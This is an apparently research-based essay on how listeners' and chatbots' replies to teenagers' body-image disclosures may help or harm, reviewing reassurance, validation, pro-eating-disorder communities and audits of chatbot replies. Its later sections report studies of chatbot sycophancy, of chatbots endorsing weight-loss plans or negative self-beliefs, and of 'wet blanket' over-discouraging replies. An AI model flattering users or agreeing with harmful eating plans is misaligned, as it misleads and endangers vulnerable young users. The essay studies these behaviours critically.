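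The evidence on eating disorders fits this account but does not test it closely. Christensen and Haynos cite a longitudinal study of female students in which reassurance seeking predicted eating disorder symptoms. *Sex/gender-specific association between emotion regulation strategies and eating disorders symptoms*, a systematic review, describes another study in which reassurance seeking was the strongest predictor of overall symptoms. However, the studies that Christensen and Haynos reviewed measured a general tendency to seek reassurance, not reassurance seeking about weight or shape. More importantly, these findings concern how much people seek reassurance, not how the replies affect them. Frightened people ask more questions, so the correlations could arise even if reassuring replies did no harm.

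Research on body dysmorphic disorder comes closer to measuring how a reply affects the person who confides, but its results are less clear-cut. *Maternal Accommodation of Adolescent Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Hogg, Krebs and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 adolescents and their mothers at a specialist clinic in London. Every mother accommodated the disorder to some extent, meaning that she changed her own behaviour to ease her child's symptoms. 74% did so daily in at least one way, and giving reassurance was among the most common forms.

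If accommodation kept the disorder going, adolescents whose mothers accommodated more should benefit less from treatment, as research on obsessive-compulsive disorder has found. Hogg and colleagues found no such link among the 76 adolescents who had cognitive behavioural therapy and whose results were available. They suggest that reassurance may not bring even temporary relief in body dysmorphic disorder, so the cycle would never start. But the therapists may also have helped mothers to accommodate less, and the questionnaire combined reassurance with other behaviour, such as changing family routines. The result therefore weakens the case against reassurance but does not disprove it.

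People interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of the lived experiences of Body Dysmorphic Disorder* repeatedly checked their appearance because they wanted to know the truth about it, and were often left unsure which image to trust. Fallah, Hale and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight mothers of adults with the disorder for *Understanding the experience of relational accommodation for caregivers*. One had bought products for her daughter's appearance because her daughter would sit sobbing and the purchases eased her distress. Another noticed that when she was not around to help, her daughter had to deal with the distress herself. Both knew that accommodating might be unhelpful, but found it hard to watch their children suffer.

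On this account, reassurance is the harmful reply to the lunch disclosure. Reassuring the teenager once would probably do little damage, but it becomes a problem if she comes back every evening for the same answer. Emotional validation acknowledges her feelings without giving a judgment for her to doubt.

### Self-verification

Reassurance may also fail because the teenager doesn't want to be contradicted. Self-verification theory, which William Swann set out in 1983, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is negative. People use their self-views to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to act, so a compliment that contradicts a firmly held view can be unsettling. According to *The Trouble with Change* (1997), people with negative self-views seek out partners who think badly of them, prompt those partners to judge them unfavourably,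 and perceive more negativity than is there.

People who think poorly of themselves can still enjoy praise. In a 1987 experiment, Swann and colleagues found that unfavourable feedback hurt these people, but they considered it more accurate than favourable feedback.

Thomas Joiner applied the theory to bulimia in a 1999 study of female undergraduates. Women with more bulimic symptoms were more interested in negative feedback, including about their appearance, and this interest was associated with later body dissatisfaction and bulimic symptoms. The finding suggests that some people who dislike their bodies invite others to agree with them. It is weaker evidence about what agreement does to them, because women who want criticism may not receive it, and those who were already getting worse may have wanted it more.

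It can be hard to tell whether someone wants comfort or confirmation. Hogg and colleagues suggest that some apparent reassurance seeking in body dysmorphic disorder may be an attempt to confirm a negative self-image. *Best friends' and adolescents' depressive symptoms in early adolescence* (2026) describes a theory in which depressed people seek both reassurance and negative feedback, and eventually wear down those close to them. A "no" might briefly relieve a girl who asks "Do I look fat in this?", or she might take it as proof that her friend doesn't understand.

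Under self-verification theory, agreeing with the teenager's belief would be the most harmful reply to the lunch disclosure, because it would confirm something she already suspects. Reassurance would more likely fail than do harm, and she might start arguing that she is ugly, as friends did about themselves in half of the conversations Becker and colleagues collected. Emotional validation could satisfy her wish to be understood without confirming her belief that she is disgusting. But the theory applies best to views people hold with confidence, and a 14-year-old whose opinion of her body changes from week to week may be less attached to the negative one.

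### Approval as a reward

A listener can also encourage a behaviour by enjoying talk about it. In a 1996 study, Thomas Dishion and colleagues filmed 206 boys aged 13 and 14, each talking with a friend, and recorded how the friends responded to talk about breaking rules. Delinquent pairs tended to laugh at this talk, while other pairs laughed more at ordinary conversation. Pairs who laughed more at rule-breaking talk also produced more of it. This process, which Dishion called "deviancy training", predicted increases in delinquency over the next two years.

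The training can happen without argument or instruction. For example, a boy mentions stealing something, his friend laughs, and the boy tells a better story next time. By the time he has another chance to steal, he has rehearsed the idea with a friend who enjoyed hearing about it.

For the lunch disclosure, the closest equivalent is agreeing with the plan. Agreeing with the goal would have a similar effect if the listener praised the teenager whenever she mentioned wanting to be thinner. Emotional validation rewards her for confiding, which is usually good, but a listener who was attentive only when she talked about her body could teach her to talk about it more. Winecoff and Klyman list excessive focus on the body as a risk separate from reinforcing negative self-beliefs, and a kind listener could contribute to it in this way.

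The analogy with delinquency has serious limits. The boys Dishion studied had chosen their friends, so a boy already heading for more trouble may have picked a friend who found trouble funny. Delinquent friends can also provide an accomplice, an opportunity and a reputation, whereas a teenager can skip lunch alone and often wants to hide it. Laughter between boys who know each other is a different reward from a chatbot's friendly sentence. In the closest evidence on body talk, Cruwys and colleagues found that women preferred friends who seemed to follow their group's norms about fat talk, but the study did not track anyone long enough to see whether approval changed how they ate.

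### Emotional validation in therapy

These risks don't justify a cold reply. Therapists use emotional validation deliberately, most famously in dialectical behaviour therapy, which Marsha Linehan developed for people with intense emotions who harm themselves. The therapist shows the patient that a feeling makes sense in the circumstances while working to change the behaviour that follows from it. A listener responding this way to the lunch disclosure would take the teenager's shame seriously and then talk with her about why she shouldn't skip the meal.

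Experiments support the idea that people calm down more easily when a listener accepts their feelings. In a 2011 study, Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti gave participants stressful mental arithmetic and randomly assigned them to hear validating or invalidating responses to their distress. Those who heard invalidating responses had more negative feelings and faster heart rates. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of validation from the harm of being dismissed, and frustration with arithmetic is very different from shame about one's body.

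The effect of validation is also difficult to isolate in therapy, since patients receive it along with many other things. Christensen and Haynos note that research on helpful responses has tended to combine validation with supportive listening and reappraisal (helping someone see a situation differently). Validation is well established in clinical practice, but there is little evidence for it as a single reply to a teenager's body-image disclosure.

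### Writing when nobody replies

People may also benefit from putting their feelings into words even when nobody answers. *Effectiveness of written emotional disclosure interventions for eating disorders* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 randomised trials with 1,444 participants. Most trials recruited students with concerns about their bodies or other risk factors, and only one required a diagnosed eating disorder. Participants typically wrote for 10 to 45 minutes at a time, often in three sessions.

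| Outcome | Trials that measured it | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder symptoms | 8 | −0.20 standard deviations | −0.34 to −0.05 |
| Body dissatisfaction | 5 | 0.37 standard deviations | 0.21 to 0.52 |
| Internalisation of the thin ideal | 4 | 0.42 standard deviations | 0.22 to 0.62 |
| Negative feelings | 4 | 0.51 standard deviations | −0.24 to 1.27 |
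| Anxiety | 2 | 0.43 points on a questionnaire | −0.77 to 1.63 |
| Depression | 2 | −0.66 points on a questionnaire | −1.78 to 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the results for symptoms, body dissatisfaction and internalisation as improvements, and found no significant effect on the other three outcomes. The negative number for symptoms means that people who wrote had lower scores. The positive numbers for body dissatisfaction and internalisation probably show how far scores fell, because Wang and colleagues describe them as differences between scores before and after the intervention. If they followed the same convention as the number for symptoms, they would mean that writing made both worse.

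Writing about feelings had a small effect on symptoms. If scores followed a bell curve, about 58% of those who did it would have fewer symptoms than the average person in the comparison group, against 50% if the writing did nothing. This is still the most useful of the results, because in most of the trials the comparison group also wrote for researchers, but about a neutral topic. Wang and colleagues calculated this effect after removing one trial whose results differed from the rest.

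The results for body image are less secure. All five trials that measured body dissatisfaction compared writing with no intervention, so some of the benefit could have come from attention or from expecting to feel better. The figure for the thin ideal comes from two of the four trials that measured it, because Wang and colleagues excluded the other two to resolve a large disagreement between results. In one of the remaining trials, students spent 10 minutes writing in each two-hour session led by their peers. Wang and colleagues judged three of the 13 trials to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about another five.

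The exercises also differed from typing harsh thoughts to a chatbot. Some participants wrote about painful emotions, but others wrote themselves an encouraging letter from a friend's point of view or described a very happy moment, so part of the benefit may have come from practising a kinder view. The participants were also older than many teenagers who confide in chatbots, with an average age of about 17 in the youngest samples and 35 in the oldest.

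The trials still provide a baseline that comparisons with friends lack. A teenager who describes her day to a chatbot is also writing about her feelings, and the writing might make her feel better whatever the chatbot replies. To judge the reply, researchers would need to know how she would have fared if she had written the same words and received no answer, as well as if she had told a friend. Otherwise the benefit of writing could hide the harm of a bad reply. Teenagers who confided in a chatbot for a month might improve slightly and still do worse than they would have with a diary.

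## What pro-eating-disorder communities show

Pro-eating-disorder communities present anorexia or bulimia as a way of life rather than an illness. Friends usually contradict a teenager's complaint about her weight, but in these communities she can find people who accept her disordered eating or encourage it. Among peers, they most closely resemble the chatbot people worry about, because many members already have symptoms, confide in strangers online and hear that others feel the same. If validation alone makes disordered eating worse, the evidence should be easiest to find in these communities.

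### What the sites and feeds offer

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes communities where members post images of very thin bodies to inspire weight loss, share advice on losing weight and hiding it from others, and set public goals that they hold each other to. Some members compete, and some look for a partner to diet with. The same communities offer empathy, a place to vent and the company of people who understand. That company can be a relief, because shame and fear of stigma keep some people with eating disorders from seeking treatment, according to *What Topics Do Members of the Eating Disorder Online Community Discuss* (2022).

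Digitale (2010), writing for Stanford's medical school about the first large-scale analysis of pro-eating-disorder sites, reports that most of the sites recognised eating disorders as a disease, although users could also encourage one another in unhealthy eating. *'I Love You to the Bones'* (Ward, 2007), a study of one message board, found that participants saw anorexia as a source of stability and control.

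Members who post may get a negative reply or none at all. A 2016 study by Chang and Bazarova found that posts with emotional words linked to stigma generally drew negative feedback from other members, according to Mento, Silvestri and colleagues (2021) in *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females*. Lerman, Karnati and colleagues (2023), in *Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, analysed about 2.5 million posts from Twitter, now X. Posts meant to motivate weight loss averaged about 100 retweets or more, but only about 0.5 replies or fewer. Requests for a companion or coach got the most replies, about one each, so many members are more like an audience than people in a conversation.

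This material has also spread well beyond dedicated sites. *Blurring the Boundaries* (2026), a study of TikTok, describes content ranging from open advocacy to trends that only draw attention to weight and shape. A teenager can now come across it without joining a group or telling anyone how she feels.

### What users report

Jenny Wilson, Rebecka Peebles and colleagues published one of the few surveys of young patients in *Pediatrics* in December 2006. HealthDay reported that they sent questionnaires to the parents of almost 700 people who had been assessed for an eating disorder at a children's hospital at Stanford, and received replies from 76 patients and 106 parents. With so few replies, the patients who answered may differ from those who didn't.

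About 35.5% of the patients, or 27 people, had visited pro-eating-disorder sites, according to HealthDay's summary. Of these, 96% said they had learned new weight-loss or purging techniques there. So did 46.4% of those who visited sites meant to promote recovery, which suggests that users can pick up harmful ideas even on sites meant to help them. Visitors to pro-eating-disorder sites had been ill for longer and spent less time on schoolwork. The sites may have made them worse, or a longer illness may have given them more time to find one. More than half of the parents did not know whether their child had visited such a site, CBS News reported.

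Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger survey, which Peebles, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age*, describe. In 2006 they recruited 1,291 adults through links on the sites themselves. The participants were 22 on average, and 97% were women. Only 13% were in treatment. Many had also used recovery sites, which allows a comparison:

| What users reported | Pro-eating-disorder sites | Recovery sites |
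|---|---|---|
| Felt very or extremely supported in the past month | 61% | 16% |
| Found a community very much or completely like themselves | 61% | 19% |
| Posted messages | 54% | 21% |
| Learned about weight-loss methods | 61% | 28% |

The gap in support is large, but Peebles and colleagues' recruitment method probably widened it, because someone who had found a recovery site more helpful might have stopped visiting the sites where the survey appeared.

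About 37% of visitors came mainly for motivation to lose weight and 26% mainly for support, while just two people out of 1,211 came mainly for help with recovery. More people felt very or extremely supported (736) than had posted a message (696), so at least some felt supported without posting, perhaps by reading what others wrote.

Heavy users, who had visited at least daily for a year or more, averaged 4.89 on a 0-to-6 questionnaire about disordered eating. Light users averaged 4.0, nearly one standard deviation lower. Use of the sites still predicted scores after Peebles and colleagues accounted for age, weight and quality of life, but much more weakly than quality of life did. The survey was cross-sectional, so people may visit more because they are more ill.

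### A mock site and nine studies

An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decide who sees which site. *Pondering Pro-Anorexia Websites* (Eating Disorders Review, 2007) describes one by Anna Bardone-Cone and Kamila Cass, who looked at more than 300 pro-anorexia websites and then built their own. It contained a creed, a chat board, advice on restricting food and hiding it, and a gallery that included models and severely emaciated women. The researchers randomly assigned 235 female undergraduates to spend 25 minutes on the mock pro-anorexia site (84 students), a fashion site with average-sized models (76) or a site about home décor (75).

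After viewing the pro-anorexia site, the women were in a worse mood and had lower social self-esteem and less confidence about their appearance. They saw themselves as heavier and compared themselves more with the women in the pictures. They also thought they were more likely to exercise and think about their weight that day or the next.

The experiment measured the women's feelings and expectations straight after the viewing, and did not follow up what they ate. The fashion site did not produce the same effect, so looking at images of women was not enough to cause it. The two sites differed in both images and text, so the experiment cannot show which of these was responsible. A fourth group, shown the thin images without the messages, would have helped. Bardone-Cone and Cass suggested testing whether photos, chat and tips together have more effect than images alone.

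The participants also believed they were helping to examine website content. They were not there to confide in anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when someone discloses distress and receives an encouraging answer.

*A Meta‐Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro‐Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) combined the research available by then, only nine studies, and reported effects in standard deviations. The last column below assumes a bell curve, with 50% meaning no effect.

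| Outcome | Studies | Effect size | Exposed people worse off than the unexposed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body dissatisfaction | 5 | 0.41 | 66% |
| Dieting | 6 | 0.68 | 75% |
| Negative feelings | 3 | 1.00 | 84% |
| Bulimic symptoms | 4 | 0.22 (not significant) | 59% |

The largest effect is on negative feelings, which can change within minutes. The result for bulimic symptoms is too imprecise to be good evidence of safety, since the reported p-value of 0.73 implies a margin of error of more than one standard deviation in each direction. *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* (Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer, 2021) points out that it is unclear whether the effects last and that the evidence includes surveys as well as experiments. Some of the difference in dieting may therefore have existed before anyone visited a site.

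### Following members over months

Feldhege and colleagues tried to fill that gap with data from a pro-eating-disorder forum on Reddit, where users could display and update their current and desired weight beside their name. The researchers tracked 1,170 users over 15 months, until Reddit banned the forum in November 2018. On average, these users reported losing weight, as did those who were already severely underweight. Users who posted and commented more reported losing more weight, while the statistical model predicted that the least active would gain some. Average goal weights also fell, so some users may have kept lowering their goal as they approached it.

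This is better evidence than a single survey because it records change, but Feldhege and colleagues go too far in saying that it demonstrates harmful effects. They had no comparison group of similar people outside the forum, and they acknowledge that an observational study cannot establish the cause. They also had to leave out 4,101 of the 5,372 users who displayed such figures, because those users had posted them only once. People whose weight stays the same have little reason to update it, so the sample probably overrepresents people who were losing weight.

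More active users did not lower their goals faster than less active ones. If encouragement from the group had been pulling members towards a thinner ideal, one might expect the most active members to shift most. However, the study measured activity by counting what each user wrote, and did not measure whether others responded with encouragement.

Newer work covers more people and platforms but doesn't examine the replies much more closely. Lerman and colleagues (2024) compared 2.6 million posts on X with nearly 15,000 TikTok videos and about 400,000 Reddit submissions and comments. On X, the groups promoting anorexia mostly reposted one another and had little contact with anyone else. Discussion of eating disorders was more mixed in with other topics on Reddit and focused more on recovery on TikTok.

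In *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media* (2026), Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks had 62 women with anorexia or bulimia and 81 without an eating disorder report their social media use, mood and eating for seven days. This design can link daily exposure to daily behaviour, but the study compares only exposure to different types of content. Nineteen of the articles in *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (2026), a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, also analyse what people post.

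### Illness often comes before the site

As with friends, much of the link could arise because people who already have eating disorders seek out these sites. Participants in the survey by Peebles and colleagues first visited a pro-eating-disorder site at almost 19 on average, more than four years after their eating disorders began. The researchers interpreted visiting the sites as a later consequence of illness rather than an early cause.

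That participants became ill before they found the sites is less convincing evidence for teenagers today. Someone aged 22 in 2006 was 14 in about 1998, when far fewer teenagers were online, so many participants could hardly have found the sites before they became ill. A 14-year-old now may see this material in the same month she starts her first diet. The order also doesn't rule out that a site could help to keep an eating disorder going, even if it played no part in starting it.

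People sometimes find these communities without looking for them. About a third of the participants in the 2006 survey had discovered the sites by chance. In 2023, Lerman and colleagues found that pro-eating-disorder hashtags on X were closely connected with popular ones about dieting and mental health. The 2024 paper cites an audit in which TikTok recommended far more harmful videos to people with eating disorders than to a comparison group. A correlation between exposure and illness may therefore partly reflect platforms recommending such content to people who are already ill.

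In both papers, Lerman and colleagues compare these communities to radicalisation, in which people who feel they don't matter find a group that gives them an identity and isolates them from other views. The comparison is plausible as a description of the groups on X, but Lerman and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that they have no evidence that joining causes an eating disorder or makes one worse. Mento and colleagues, who reviewed 12 studies with a focus on teenage girls, reach a similar position but are less consistent. They say in their abstract that such blogs play an important role in the origins of anorexia and bulimia, but they conclude that the sites do not cause eating disorders, though they can encourage them. They also note that few empirical studies exist.

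### What removal does

Even if pro-eating-disorder sites do more harm than good, a ban could take away the only place where many users talk about their eating. Most users surveyed by Peebles and colleagues were getting no treatment, and most felt a great deal of support on the sites. Feldhege and colleagues call the sites' potential benefits negligible beside the risks, but they did not measure any benefits.

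It is unknown whether that loss outweighs the gain. In 2024, Lerman and colleagues argued that moderation works, because the two platforms that moderated more strictly had less material promoting eating disorders. This is some evidence about what remains visible, but weaker evidence about users, because moderators had already deleted some of the material the researchers might otherwise have collected, and the platforms differ in many other ways. The study did not measure whether users of the stricter platforms ate more normally.

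The evidence that removing content does harm is also indirect. Lerman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that very strict moderation can silence personal stories and remove support. In their own TikTok data, some misspelled hashtags, which users may have invented to get around the filters, led to videos about recovery. Rules aimed at pro-eating-disorder content may therefore have made recovery content harder to find.

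*The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications* (2025) describes similar evasion on Instagram, which one study attributed partly to users' wish to keep their sense of community. It also cites a finding that the pro-eating-disorder posts removed from Instagram were associated with a higher risk of self-harm and suicide. The people whose posts are removed may therefore be those who most need someone to notice them.

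Bans may not end a community. New forums appeared almost immediately after Reddit's ban in 2018, and administrators quickly took most of them down. One survived, possibly because it did not let members display their weight. Feldhege and colleagues think this rule mainly hid harm from moderators and researchers rather than preventing it. They may be right, but the rule might also have reduced competition between members while leaving them free to comfort each other. Nobody seems to have compared members' eating before and after the change. Such a comparison would be useful because the rule changed what members could post but let them stay in contact.

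### Validation apart from images and techniques

Suppose the teenager who plans to skip lunch posts her message on one of these sites and someone answers, "I know exactly how you feel. I'm doing it too, we can do it together." The reply acknowledges her feeling and endorses her plan. It also offers company, gives her someone to compare herself with and appears beside pictures of very thin bodies. If she eats less the next day, any of these could be the reason.

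Researchers often make this worse by using "validation" in different senses. *Blurring the Boundaries* uses the word for approval of behaviours that clinicians treat as symptoms, which is agreement with the plan. The papers by Lerman and colleagues use it alongside emotional support for people who feel stigmatised, which is closer to emotional validation.

The 2024 comparison, which used software to estimate the emotions in posts and replies, provides the closest evidence on replies. In the pro-anorexia groups on X, posts contained more sadness, fear, anger and disgust than those of other groups, and replies contained more joy and love. The same pattern appeared in a group that criticised those communities, and in Reddit forums about eating disorders and mental health. Warm replies to distressed people therefore do not distinguish a harmful community from a less harmful one. The pro-anorexia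 groups differed from the others in what they promoted and in how little they heard from outsiders.

Warmth may still be harmful, since a kind answer may be what keeps someone in a group that is bad for her. Lerman and colleagues suggest as much, but they did not follow individuals to see whether those who received warmer replies stayed longer or became more ill. Their software also could not identify what a warm reply was encouraging, so it might count both "I love you, please eat something" and "I love you, keep going" as love. By contrast, a tool for detecting toxic language often flagged critics of pro-anorexia groups, who swore and traded insults, although Lerman and colleagues thought their posts posed little risk.

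There is reasonable evidence that a short visit to a site combining all these elements can make young women feel worse about themselves, and that the heaviest users tend to be the most ill. There is no comparable estimate of the effect of supportive replies alone. To produce one, researchers would have to keep the images and advice the same and vary only the replies, or keep the replies equally warm and vary whether they endorsed the feeling, the belief or the plan.

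## How chatbots answer body-image disclosures, and how to test them

Researchers can't easily vary only the replies on a forum, because members write what they like. With a chatbot, they can run an audit, sending the same message hundreds of times, then changing one sentence and counting how the answers change. An audit can show whether chatbots agree with disclosures like those teenagers make, but not how that agreement affects teenagers.

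### Why chatbots tend to agree

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. They then train it on example conversations that show how an assistant should respond, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Usually, they next train it on human preferences. People pick the better of two replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with that second model.

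Suppose raters compare two equally well-written replies to someone who is sure of being right, and 55 times out of 100 they pick the one that agrees with that person. A scoring model trained on their choices learns to score agreement slightly higher. The chatbot is then trained to produce replies that score higher, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency to agree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which both people and scoring models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies.

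Users are more divided when they talk about sycophancy directly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed written discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% were positive about it or related behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern, for instance that it could validate harmful thoughts.

Yang and colleagues doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. On a test of advice to users, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during supervised fine-tuning, then to 87.9% during preference training. The other two models' scores also rose sharply during fine-tuning, then fell slightly during preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of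 model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Preference training may still contribute to the agreement. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen replies tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from leading models that had already gone through preference training, and it may contain sycophancy they learned there. The three models are far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, whose training data are secret. But if example conversations teach much of the agreement, developers can't remove it just by asking raters to choose differently.

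### Factual and social sycophancy

Factual sycophancy means agreeing with a claim that someone could check. For example, a model gives the right answer to a sum, then switches to a wrong one when the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made models change an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks.

Social sycophancy concerns the user's self-image. A test called ELEPHANT defines it as protecting the image users want to have of themselves when they ought to hear criticism or correction. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, describe the four forms it measures:

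- **Validation** affirms the user's perspective or behaviour.
- **Indirectness** softens criticism or guidance.
- **Framing** accepts the user's description of the situation.
- **Moral sycophancy** takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

The definition fits body-image disclosures poorly because it assumes that users want to be seen favorably. If a teenager writes "I look disgusting", protecting her self-image would mean reassuring her, while accepting her framing would mean agreeing that she is disgusting. A single score for social sycophancy could count these opposite replies as the same.

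*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that may suit body-image disclosures better. The test labels each claim a user makes by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is. A grader can then separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

Klem and Peters ran ELEPHANT on four models, testing each through both its consumer website and the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. For the first three forms of sycophancy, they used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. For moral sycophancy, they used 1,000 disputes, each told once from each side. They counted a model as sycophantic if it told both parties they were not at fault.

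| Model | Sycophantic replies on the consumer website | Sycophantic replies through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These figures pool all four forms, and one can rise while another falls. DeepSeek told both sides they were not at fault in 82.3% of disputes through the programming interface, but in 43.0% on its website. The other three models were more sycophantic overall on their websites. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on programming interfaces, so published figures may often understate sycophancy in the products teenagers use.

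Some of the replies counted in the 80% rate may be harmless, since Klem and Peters acknowledge that validation and indirect criticism can simply be good manners. Results from prompts about a quarrel with a flatmate also may not apply to disclosures about one's body. Model rankings depend on the test too. In an earlier comparison that Klem and Peters cite, Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual sycophancy and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

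OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but comparable scores for the latest ones do not seem to be public. Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common.

The instructions a company gives a chatbot can affect its answers as much as the underlying model does. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four personas. The one told to be objective validated users in about 50% of replies, while the mildly and strongly sycophantic ones each did so in about 94%. Companion chatbots depend on such instructions, so testing the underlying model is a poor guide to how a persona built on it will answer.

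### Seven categories of risk

None of these tests is about eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman's interviews with 15 experts give a better idea of what a dangerous reply would look like there. The first two columns below describe their seven categories. The third applies the distinctions between replies to the lunch disclosure, an example they did not use.

| Category | What it covers | How agreement could contribute |
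|---|---|---|
| General advice on diet and health | Meal plans, exercise targets and "healthy" weights | Accepts that the user should lose weight |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Support or instructions for harmful practices | Endorses the plan |
| Helping to conceal symptoms | Ways of hiding the illness from family or doctors | Goes along with the wish for secrecy |
| Creating "thinspiration" | Images or text that idealise thinness or weight loss | Supplies whatever ideal the user asks for |
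| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Confirming distorted beliefs, or rating and ranking users | Endorses the belief |
| Excessive focus on the body | Drawing attention to body parts or sensations | Follows the user's preoccupation |
| Narrow views of eating disorders | Implying that only certain people become ill | Accepts "I'm not thin enough to be ill" |

General advice is the hardest of these to judge. Christine Peat, one of the experts, pointed out that a chatbot might follow official guidance when answering a question about weight loss but have no way to detect whether the user has disordered eating. Another, Brittany Matheson, observed that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful.

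Narrower definitions of risk can miss much of this. According to Winecoff and Klyman, an early industry benchmark counted material on eating disorders only if it encouraged or endorsed intentional self-harm, and explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image. A chatbot could therefore have passed that test while agreeing with a teenager's harsh remarks about her body.

Winecoff and Klyman did not measure how often chatbot replies fall into any of the seven categories. They warn that reinforcement of negative self-beliefs is especially hard to detect, because each message can look harmless while the effect builds over many turns.

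### What audits of eating-disorder conversations have found

The earliest audits are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since released newer models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested AI tools in 2023 and 2025. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, wrote scripts for ten fictional users aged 10 to 15, some curious about weight and others probably ill. They ran each script once on ChatGPT 3.5 and once on Claude Instant between December 2023 and January 2024.

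In the twenty conversations, the chatbots often validated the user's feelings and discouraged drastic measures. They then recast losing weight as living healthily, but much of their advice was still about managing weight. A chatbot can therefore seem to correct a user's goal while agreeing with it. The chatbots also gave this advice without asking for more information, even though some of the invented users had not said whether they were underweight or overweight. The sample is too small and the models are too old to show how common any of these replies is today.

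In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) collected 3,634 posts from Reddit communities about eating disorders, along with 22,359 human responses. They then had versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral reply to the posts as a supportive peer would. The AI replies were generally longer, more polite and more repetitive than the human ones. Some models sounded more empathetic than others.

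Clinicians then examined 100 of the AI replies and found some harmful content from all four models, including possible reinforcement of disordered behaviour and a bias towards weight loss. Because they reviewed only AI replies for harm, the study doesn't show whether the people on Reddit would have given a teenager safer answers.

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, studied what makes chatbots cautious, using three small models from 2024. They built 11,712 prompts, each combining a context (what the user reveals) with a request. Risky contexts named an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking, such as a claim of professional authority. Risky requests were for things that could contribute to disordered eating, such as a very restrictive meal plan.

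| Context | Request | Qwen refused | Gemma refused | Llama refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models reacted far more to what users revealed about themselves than to their requests. Qwen complied with every risky request when the context was neutral. Like those requests, the lunch disclosure is a weak warning signal, because it contains a harmful plan but no diagnosis.

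A clinician on the research team rated 268 of the replies. Pucci and colleagues report that only 44.7% were safe, but that figure probably covers only replies that gave advice. The clinician judged every refusal safe, and the paper's detailed results imply that between 52% and 60% of the rated replies were safe when refusals are included. Even for ordinary requests in neutral contexts, 4% of Qwen's advice-giving replies were unsafe, as were about 30% of Gemma's and Llama's. The percentage for each model is based on fewer than 25 replies and one person's judgement.

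*Safer for Whom?* used newer models and 97 real questions from an eating-disorder forum. The researchers sent each question to Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, first alone and then with 16 invented profiles that varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI). About 70% of the profiles also hinted at an eating disorder, for example by mentioning a relapse. An automated judge graded every reply in Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories.

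High-risk replies were about twice as common when the question came without a profile. When the profile revealed an eating disorder, average safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100. *Safer for Whom?* interprets this as the models failing to detect the distress already present in the questions. The models did best at not helping users hide symptoms and worst at avoiding general diet advice and encouragement of disordered behaviour. They refused only 0.04% of the time, so almost all the differences lie in the content of their answers.

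The chatbots protected heavier users less. Scores for high-BMI profiles were about 15 points lower with Gemma and GLM and 25 points lower with Qwen, while the gaps by gender and race were generally under five points. Some extra caution towards thin users makes sense, because their profiles described people who were already underweight and wanted to lose more, but people of any size can starve themselves. Sharon Maxwell, an activist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, went undiagnosed for 19 years and blames the assumption that only thin people have eating disorders.

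Part of the BMI gap may also come from the automated judge, which received the user's profile along with the reply. A clinician checked the judge's grades only for questions sent without a profile. Nobody tested whether the judge graded the same reply more strictly when the profile described a thin user.

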